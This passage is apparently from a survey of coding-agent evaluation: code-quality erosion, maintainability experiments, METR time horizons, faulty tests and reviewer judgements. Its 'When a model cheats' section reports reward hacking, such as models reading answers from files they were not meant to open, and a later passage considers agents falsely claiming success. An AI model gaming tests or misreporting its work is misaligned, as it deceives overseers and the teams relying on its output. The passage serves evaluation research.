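ChainSWE also provides little evidence about projects that last for weeks. The agent received all the bugs in a chain in one request and worked on them in a single session, which lasted about six minutes on average with StateHarness. Records should matter most when a new session begins without the old one's context, as in the shop's third week, but the experiment didn't test that. Most *Multi-step SWE* tasks include an instruction to keep a handoff note in the workspace, but the researchers report no comparison with and without the note.

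## How code quality changes as agents extend their own code

Suppose the shop's `refund_order` function refunds card payments and passes its tests. The team then asks for refunds on gift cards, and later for partial refunds. Each time, the agent adds a branch to the same function and copies the lines that check the amount, and all the tests pass. In the fifth week, the team decides that refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval, so the agent has to change every copy of the check. If it misses the copy for gift cards, large gift card refunds go out without approval.

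The copies did no harm until the rule changed, so no earlier test could detect them. Programmers use the term *technical debt* when a change that meets today's request makes later changes harder, as these copies did. Most studies of technical debt in agents' code measure properties such as length or complexity and assume that worse values mean more work later. A few have agents make later changes and count how often those changes fail.

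### A benchmark that leaves the design to the agent

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured how a program's properties change as an agent extends it. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total, called checkpoints. One problem is a command-line tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or regular expressions.
2. Support JavaScript and C++.
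3. Match patterns in the structure of the code as well as in its text.
4. Add more precise ways to select code, and fix the matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific code through its first version has much more to rewrite at the second and fifth checkpoints than one that keeps language handling in a single place.

The specifications describe only what a user can observe, such as a command's arguments and output, and the hidden tests run the program from outside. The benchmark doesn't prescribe functions or modules because it is meant to measure the consequences of the agent's own design decisions. Tasks built from existing projects are limited in this respect because the developers have already chosen the architecture. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new session with the new specification and its own earlier code, but without the earlier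 conversation.

### Erosion and verbosity

*Structural erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It builds on *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions such as `if` statements and loops. Each function *f* gets a mass that combines its complexity with its number of source lines (SLOC):

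$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with } CC > 10}{\text{total mass of all functions}}$$

The shop's agent could add gift cards and partial refunds inside `refund_order` or in functions of their own:

```
Everything in one function
  refund_order       14 × √49 = 98    (CC above 10)
  find_payment        4 × √25 = 20
  erosion = 98 / 118 ≈ 0.83

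Separate functions
  refund_order        8 × √25 = 40
  refund_gift_card    4 × √16 = 16
  refund_part         4 × √16 = 16
  find_payment        4 × √25 = 20
  erosion = 0 / 92 = 0
```

Both versions can pass the same tests. However, the cutoff makes the score very sensitive to small changes in small programs. If the long function had a complexity of 10, erosion would be 0, and one more `if` would raise it to 0.79.

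*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{lines flagged by rules} \cup \text{cloned lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

The rules flag patterns such as a loop over list positions where Python can loop over the items directly. If a 100-line file has 20 flagged lines and 15 cloned lines, and 5 lines are both, its verbosity is (20 + 15 − 5) / 100 = 0.30.

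A verbosity score depends on the list of rules used to calculate it. Orlanski and colleagues describe 137 rules in their paper, while the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page uses 205, so verbosity scores from the two are not comparable. For what appears to be the same GPT-5.5 run, the paper reports a verbosity of 0.32 and the leaderboard 0.27, though both report an erosion of 0.49.

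### What happened as the programs grew

No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. The table shows five of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested, most of them in their makers' own harnesses:

| Model | All tests, including earlier checkpoints' | All tests for the current checkpoint | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
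| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The percentages are shares of the 196 checkpoints. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows outright, so most failures came from error handling, unstated edge cases and broken earlier features. In October 2026, GPT-5.5 still led the leaderboard, which listed no newer models and so doesn't show how Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would perform.

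Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program went from 3.6 highly complex functions to 23.7. In one problem, Opus 4.7's `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches. Across the benchmark, almost all the growth in verbosity came from such duplication. Duplicated code increased by 96%, while the density of lines flagged by the rules rose by 0.3%.

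Agents also did worse at later checkpoints. The share that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Poor structure may have contributed, but the later specifications could also be harder. Orlanski and colleagues didn't separate the two by having agents start the later specifications from well-structured code.

### Comparison with human-maintained repositories

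Programs written by people also deteriorate. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits from the history of each of 473 Python repositories:

| | Agents | Human-maintained repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity rose | 75.5% of runs | 68% of repositories |
| Erosion rose | 77% of runs | 53% of repositories |

The gap between the agents' programs and the human-written repositories is large. Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program, and erosion was about the same in hobby projects as in the most popular ones. But the researchers based the verbosity rules partly on wasteful patterns they had seen agents produce, so the rules may miss the ways people waste lines. Also, no people attempted the benchmark's problems, which ask for new, self-contained programs.

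Verbosity rose in similar shares of agent and repository histories (75.5% and 68%). Orlanski and colleagues emphasize speed: verbosity grew about seven times faster per step in agents' code, and erosion five times faster. These steps are not equivalent, because an agent's step adds a whole set of features to a small program, while a repository's step is the interval between two sampled commits. The ratios therefore don't mean that agents degrade code five or seven times as much for the same amount of work.

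### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues also gave three models a prompt that listed habits to avoid, including overly large functions, long chains of `if` and `else`, and needless checks. The table compares the plain prompt with this one:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
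| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The prompt produced cleaner code from the first checkpoint, but the code generally still got worse as the agent extended it. Only GPT-5.4 ended with better scores than it started with. A second prompt, which told the agent to plan before coding, had a smaller effect on quality and reduced the solve rate by an average of 3.6 points. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

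The prompt describes much of what the metrics count, so lower scores show that agents followed it. If less erosion made programs easier to extend, the agents should also have solved more of the later checkpoints, but none of the three models solved more checkpoints overall. GPT-5.5 solved 11 fewer, even though its erosion fell by more than half. These results don't support the idea that lower erosion leads to more successful changes, though each figure seems to come from a single run, and the prompt may have had other effects that cancelled out a benefit, such as drawing effort away from edge cases.

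### Large generated projects

The programs in SlopCodeBench are fairly small. For *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) generated ten larger applications with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. These web, mobile and utility applications averaged 16,965 lines. A person guided the work feature by feature, and in manual checks the applications met an average of 91% of the functional requirements.

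Two analysis tools searched the code for design problems. CodeScene reported 1,305. SonarQube's count was 3,193 after the researchers removed 1,612 false positives, about a third of its original reports. Duplicated code, high complexity and overly long methods were among the most common problems.

These numbers are hard to interpret. SonarQube's total is about 19 issues per thousand lines, but Kashif and colleagues had no human-written versions of the same applications to compare it with. The two tools agreed on only 133 issues. The study shows that an application can do nearly everything requested and still contain many patterns that reviewers dislike, but nobody then changed the applications to see whether those patterns made the work harder.

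### Existing projects that adopt agents

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, followed 74 established Java projects from six months before they adopted a coding agent to six months after. They identified adoption from instruction files and commits that credited an agent. For each month, they compared the change in these projects with that in 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agents, so that trends common to both groups would cancel out.

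They counted *architectural smells*, which are suspicious patterns in the dependencies between parts of a program. One example is a cyclic dependency, in which billing and orders depend on each other. Smells differ from violations of a project's own rules. For instance, a one-way import from orders into billing breaks the shop's event-bus rule but does not create a cycle.

After adoption, the number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, which looks like an improvement. But the number of smells had hardly changed (+1.1%), while the code had grown by 12.8%. A project with 300 smells in 100,000 lines would go from 3.0 per thousand lines to about 2.7 without anyone having removed a single smell. (The estimated fall is smaller than in this example because of how the researchers transformed the data.)

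Larsen and Moghaddam found no evidence that agents damage architecture in established projects within six months. Some damage is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the number of smells runs from about −8% to +11%. Many of the projects that dropped out were among the largest, because the analysis tool ran out of memory on them. Six months may be too short for problems to accumulate, and the adoption date doesn't show how much of the later code agents wrote.

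Results are worse in studies of individual functions. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar method and found that code analysis warnings rose by about 18% after projects adopted agents. Cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by about 39%. Both increases lasted, but development sped up substantially only in projects that hadn't used AI tools before, and mostly at the start. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them, but they haven't tested this.

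The growth of the code complicates these results too. Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, in which warnings rose by 30% and lines of code by 28.6%. They read this as a decline in quality per line, but warnings per line rose by only about 1%. Complexity rose by 41%, clearly more than the lines of code.

Code quality may also depend on how a project configures its agents. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), quality declined most after adoption in the projects with the least developed AI configuration, such as instruction files. Teams that maintain such files may also review code more carefully, so the files may not be the reason for the difference. Even in the projects with the most elaborate configuration, the density of duplicated lines rose by 31.4%.

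### Whether the metrics predict harder changes

A long or complex program is a problem for the shop if later changes fail more often or take more work. Orlanski and colleagues checked how well several metrics at one checkpoint predicted the pass rate and cost at the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Metric | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
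|---|---|---|
| Structural erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicted whether the agent would pass the next checkpoint's tests, and changing the cutoff or the weighting of function size made little difference. A plain line count was a better predictor, especially of cost, perhaps because agents have more to read in a longer program. But programs are also longest at the late checkpoints, so part of line count's predictive power may come from the specifications at those checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, which is a real change in the code but isn't evidence that the code became harder for agents to extend.

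### The same change on human and agent code

A direct test holds the later change fixed and varies who wrote the code underneath. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built such a test from 1,377 tasks in four existing benchmarks. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. The researchers delete the body of the developers' `refund_order` function and keep its name and parameters.
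2. An agent writes a new body. It must pass the existing tests without already adding partial refunds, the feature that comes next.
3. The agent adds partial refunds to its own version and, separately, to the developers' version.
4. The same tests grade both results.

The table shows how much the success rate changed, in percentage points, when agents built on agent code instead of human code:

| Benchmark | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
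|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The FeatBench row is weak evidence because it covers only 16 tasks, so GPT-5's 12.5-point drop amounts to two tasks. Patel and colleagues discount Sonnet's gain there for this reason but treat GPT-5's loss as a possible sign that maintenance is harder. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger. In the 454 cases where the agent succeeded from only one of the two versions, that version was the human one 64.3% of the time. If authorship made no difference, the share should be close to half.

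Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted which version would succeed. Differences in the complexity and length of the first piece of code did not, although the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect. A change in how the agent's code validated input or handled errors did, multiplying the odds that only the human version would succeed by 1.83. Such a change could look like this:

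```python
payment = order.payment                      # developers: error if missing
payment = getattr(order, "payment", None)    # agent: continues without one
```

If no existing test covers an order without a payment, both versions pass, but a later test that expects the error fails on the agent's version. The agent's code behaves differently from the original, which is a separate problem from being hard to change. A model that judged the failures linked 20.6% of them to a difference of this kind, so most of the gap remains unexplained. Some of the gap could exist because the models may have seen the developers' code in training and be more familiar with it.

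The agents also filled in functions whose names and parameters already existed. This left them little freedom to design anything, so the experiment can't show whether an agent's choice of architecture makes later work harder.

### Hard-to-change code or inherited failures

The most direct measurement of maintenance cost separates code that is hard to extend from code that is already broken. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, arranged real changes from 50 Python projects into 100 sequences of three. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Five coding systems, each with two models, gave 1,996 such pairs:

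| Code the agent inherited from itself | Success compared with developers' code |
|---|---|
| All cases | −5.6 points |
| Already failed tests for an earlier change | −7.6 points |
| Passed all earlier tests, and the new task was still unsolved | +2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1) |

Agents did worse on their own code with every combination of system and model. But the disadvantage disappeared when that code passed all the earlier tests, and the 95% interval for those cases rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt lies mainly in failures that agents leave behind. This fits the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which agents had trouble with code that looked finished but was flawed.

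Pan and colleagues also report a gap of 14.0 points when all earlier tests must pass along with the new ones. Part of that gap comes from counting the same failures twice, because two thirds of the agents' starting points already failed an earlier test. The agent wasn't asked to repair that failure, so it usually failed this stricter standard even if it made the new change correctly.

For the shop, these results suggest rerunning every earlier refund test after each change before worrying about an erosion score. They are less informative about the copied amount checks in `refund_order`. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, the median change was 17 lines in one file, and the median project had 1,744 lines. Agents built on at most two of their own changes, while the shop's agent may be building on dozens by the fifth week.

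## Time horizons, faulty tests and human review

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much work a change takes, since a one-line change can require a day of debugging. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

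A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker that METR updates as it tests new models.

### From working times to a curve

METR's method has four steps:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need 2 and 4.5 hours, it is √(2 × 4.5) = 3 hours.
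2. The model attempts each task six times in a harness, within a limit on tokens and time. An automatic scorer marks each attempt, and METR's staff review the ones that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 100% down to 0%, to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

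The curve can be written as:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *p(t)* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours, and *h* is the 50% horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to 16.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length can mean that the model always solves half the tasks of that length, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR found a mixture when it examined the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the shop's refund feature is a three-hour task that the model never solves, running the agent again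 won't help.

### A 40-hour task for Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker. Its published points are about 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, and two points are enough to draw the whole curve:

```
β = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / log2(16 / 3.1) ≈ 0.585

40 hours:  p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.585 × log2(40 / 16))) ≈ 32%
80 hours:  p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.585 × log2(80 / 16))) ≈ 20%
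```

So the model would apparently succeed about a third of the time on tasks that take a person a full working week, and a fifth of the time on two-week tasks. Nobody measured these rates, though they are tempting to apply to a project like the shop's.

The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% time horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter, and the same calculation would give a success rate of 47% for the 40-hour task and 37% for the 80-hour one.

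Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer. Six attempts at each give 30 results, but these provide much less information than results from 30 separate tasks, because a model often solves a given task either every time or never. If one of the five tasks is broken, it could considerably change the curve for the longest tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains why the upper limit disappears first. To locate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can solve and harder ones that it can't. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained to show where its ability ended. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

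The method also lacks measured human times for most long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The larger suite that METR (2026) released in January, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* mentions one likely reason: in the original study, people ran out of time after eight hours. A study with that limit can't record a successful 16-hour attempt.

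The assumption of a smooth curve is less of a problem for long tasks than for short ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relation is close to a straight line. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports METR's curve at the lengths of larger software tasks, but only at lengths where there are tasks to check it against.

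### How much depends on the human times

METR averages only the successful attempts at a task. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4.5 hours, which gives a geometric mean of three hours, and a third person gives up after eight. The third person would have needed more than eight hours to finish, so the geometric mean for all three is at least the cube root of 2 × 4.5 × 8, or about 4.2 hours. METR therefore underestimates the task's length and gives too little credit to a model that solves it.

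In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to see how much such errors matter. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is how long horizons take to double as new models are released, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

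This answers part of Witkin's harsher criticism in *Against the METR graph*, which argues that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of people, and that it is hard to say what of substance the benchmark measures. If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, every time horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error changed with task length, for instance because METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

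METR's time horizons are also biased in the other direction, because the people METR hires don't know the project and need longer than someone who works on it every day. The shop's own developer might add refunds in one hour, while a contractor who has never seen the repository needs three. METR would call this a three-hour task, but an agent that completes it has saved the developer one hour of work. This lack of context makes METR's horizons too long for a team that knows its code, while the failed attempts make them too short for newcomers. The two biases are relative to different groups, so they shouldn't simply cancel out.

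### When a model cheats

A model can pass an automatic scorer without properly doing the task, such as by reading the answer from a file it wasn't supposed to open. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, and corrects the score when it finds it.

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

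An attempt with cheating can count as a failure, drop out of the calculation, or count as a success. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four:

| Treatment of the four attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 = 30% |
| Leave out | 3 of 6 = 50% |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 = 70% |

On a flat curve, differences of this size correspond to very different task lengths. The highest value for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of treatment shifts the result by the equivalent of about a year and a half of progress.

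None of the three treatments measures the model's true ability. Counting cheats as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. Leaving them out assumes they resemble the remaining tasks, which is doubtful if models cheat more on hard tasks. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model didn't do. For the shop's team, counting cheats as failures is the right choice, because a refund feature that does nothing but pass the tests doesn't give customers their money back. Desai and colleagues also counted bypasses as failures in their benchmark of project-scale tasks.

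Apart from the cheating, the two higher values, 71 and 270 hours, are also extrapolated beyond the data, because the suite has hardly any tasks longer than 16 hours.

### METR's newer tasks

METR has since begun to rely less on a single curve. Its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five difficult tasks. One tested how well the model judges conceptual arguments, and another required it to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. METR had access to the model for ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.

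*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's next set of measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes an updated plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its own researchers scored them and found none useful.

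The longer tasks address the old suite's shortage of long tasks, though their lengths are again estimates. The evaluation designs differ more fundamentally from the old suite because people judged whether the work was good. An automatic scorer could check that a proposed evaluation runs, but not whether anyone would want to use it. Similarly, code that passes its tests may not be code that a team would accept.

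### From self-contained tasks to daily work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear success criteria. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR lists ways they differ from real work: a program can score them all, none involves other agents, few require efficient use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. The shop's refund feature differs from METR's tasks in most of these ways. Several services depend on it, the event-bus rule limits the solution, and a wrong refund costs money.

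METR doesn't count a collection of unrelated small jobs as a long task either. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. That resembles the third week of the shop's project, but the suite lacks tasks of that length.

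Companies can instead measure how agents do on the work that their own staff assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates success on tasks from its research staff, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve like METR's drawn through the October figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, crosses 50% at roughly two hours. That is far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos Preview in May.

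Task length also leaves much of the variation in agents' success unexplained. Agents succeeded in 79% of OpenAI's tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. A single time horizon averages over these differences, so it overstates how well agents would do for a team whose work resembles the last group.

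In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He corrected the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He puts the corresponding METR-style horizons at 41 and 33 times these lengths, respectively.

Naam did not measure the long horizons in this comparison but derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using the rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Part of the gap also comes from METR's use of outsiders, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert in the field. Dividing the gap by ten to correct for this still leaves a factor of three or four. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate on assigned tasks even as ability rises.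 Naam's evidence is a good reason not to plan a project around a benchmark horizon, but it doesn't establish the exact size of the gap.

### False passes and false failures

Time horizons and most benchmarks for coding agents depend on automatic tests, which can be wrong in two ways. A *false pass* occurs when the tests accept a faulty solution. For example, the shop's tests might cancel only orders with a single payment, and so accept refund code that fails when an order has two. A *false failure* occurs when the tests reject a correct solution. For example, a test might call a function named `refund_amount` when the request never specified a name, or require the exact wording of an email.

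The effect on a score depends on how good the agent is. Let *c* be the share of attempts that are really correct, *f* the share of correct attempts that the tests reject, and *g* the share of faulty attempts that they accept:

$$\text{score} = c\,(1 - f) + (1 - c)\,g$$

With *f* at 10% and *g* at 20%, three agents would score as follows:

| Really correct | Correct and accepted | Faulty but accepted | Score |
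|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 34% |
| 60% | 54% | 8% | 62% |
| 90% | 81% | 2% | 83% |

The benchmark scores the weak agent too high and the strong agent too low, so it understates the difference between them. The middle agent's score is almost exactly right, but about one in eight of its accepted solutions is faulty, so a developer can't trust an individual pass just because the average is accurate.

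In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified. It examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems, about 82 in total, make up about 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every problem correctly but didn't happen to meet the unstated requirements of those tests would score at most about 84%.

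The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems on which models did badly, and faulty tests are one reason for that. This selection also makes the audit a poor way to find false passes, which occur on problems that models appear to solve. OpenAI also has an interest in the findings, since its own models are scored on the benchmark.

OpenAI also found that scores can be too high, because frontier models had seen some of the problems in training and can solve them partly from memory. It concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Faulty tests can further favour a model that remembers the developers' solution, because it also remembers the function names a test expects and can pass where a correct solution with different names would fail.

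Both kinds of error also occur outside SWE-bench. Faulty tasks in RoadmapBench lowered scores until Xu and colleagues repaired them, and the projects' own tests in LoLBench let many deliberately wrong solutions pass. Adding tests is only part of the remedy, because a new test can catch another fault but can also require something that wasn't in the request.

Broken tests also limit how reliable an agent can appear. If 2% of short tasks have tests that no correct solution can pass, no model will reach 99% on the short tasks. METR gives this as one reason for not publishing a 99% time horizon, although a company that handles customers' money would care more about that horizon than about the 50% one.

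### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

A project may reject code even if it passes a perfect test of behaviour. In August 2025, METR compared test results with whether the code was acceptable on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in a basic harness without seeing the tests, passed all the developers' tests in 38% of attempts.

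METR then had people review 15 of the changes. The reviewers looked for faults in core behaviour, tests, documentation, formatting and general code quality, and counted a change as mergeable only if it had none. None of the 15 was mergeable, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
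| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The 25% represents a single change that passed the tests but that reviewers found to be faulty. The other rows are about equally bad in both columns, so passing the tests said little about whether the rest of the work was acceptable.

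One of METR's examples is a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. The agent's version counts the characters and then handles the case of an empty string:

```js
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
    return '';
}
```

The count is always at least 1, so the program never reaches the `return`. The function still gives the right answer for an empty string, because any piece of an empty string is empty. No test of its output could expose the dead code, but a person reading the function can see it.

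The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable. For changes that had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took. An agent that produces the core of a solution can therefore still save time, even if nobody would merge its work as it stands. METR describes the estimates as rough, and the reviewers weren't the maintainers who had written the original changes.

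The study is out of date as a description of agents in late 2026, because it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and tests. The comparison with time horizons is still useful. The model's success rate on the tests was close to what its horizon predicted for tasks of that length, so the tasks weren't unusually hard. The results differed from that prediction when people judged everything the tests left out.

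Four passing changes are also too few to establish that test-passing code is never mergeable. If half of all such changes were mergeable, all four would still be unmergeable about 6% of the time. Later work with project maintainers suggests a less extreme answer. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief news summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests because of code quality and broken conventions.

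If that share held for an agent with a test score of 72%, maintainers would accept about 36% of its attempts. But maintainers also reject people's changes, sometimes over matters of taste. Researchers can't attribute the whole difference to agents without knowing how often the same maintainers would reject the developers' own solutions if they weren't told who wrote the code. A rejection can also be over a problem that takes a minute to fix, and METR's agents had only one attempt, whereas a contributor usually gets comments and a second chance.

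### Which way the errors point

| Source of error | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Tests cover only part of the request | Score too high |
| The model has seen the solution in training | Score too high |
| Undetected cheating | Score too high |
| Human times come from people new to the project | Horizon too long for a team that knows its code |
| Tests make demands that the request doesn't contain | Score too low |
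| Failed human attempts don't count towards task length | Horizon too short |
| A basic harness, or a tight limit on time or tokens | Score too low for what the model could do |
| Every attempt with cheating counts as a failure | Horizon possibly too short |
| Reviewers reject a change for a trivial fault | Share of useful work too low |

These errors can't simply be added together to get a correction, because they were measured on different models and tasks, and several of them change as models improve. False passes matter most when agents are weak, and false failures matter most when they are strong.

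Time horizons, test scores and reviewers' verdicts cover an agent's work only up to the end of a task, so they don't capture failures that emerge later. Chained benchmarks continue past that point, but they normally use tests to judge each step, so they count a departure from the design only once it breaks behaviour that a test covers.

An agent that fails a task also receives the same score whether it admits the failure or claims success. If it fails to finish the shop's refund feature, a false claim of success is much worse for the shop than an admission of failure, because the team may switch the unfinished feature on.

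Human reviewers can miss a missing connection between components because they usually read the lines that a change adds or removes. For example, every line of a handler that refunds cancelled orders may look correct, while the event subscription that should call it is absent from a file the agent never edited. No-op ablation, which replaces a component with code that does nothing and reruns the tests, can expose this, but only if an end-to-end test cancels an order.

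Reviewing changes one at a time can also miss a fault that comes from their combination. Suppose the agent adds refunds to a shop's software on Monday and discounts on Thursday, and each time writes the tax rate into the service it is working on. A reviewer can reasonably approve both changes, since each calculates the right amount. Together, they leave two copies of the tax rate in the code, a duplication that isn't visible in either change alone.

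## What reports from real long projects show

Benchmarks and reviews end when the agent hands in its work, but reports from real projects can also cover what happens when other people use the code and find bugs. Most of these reports come from the people who ran the project, and each describes a single attempt. Their value depends on how long the agents worked, what people did during that time, what they checked the result against, and what later turned out to be wrong.

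### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

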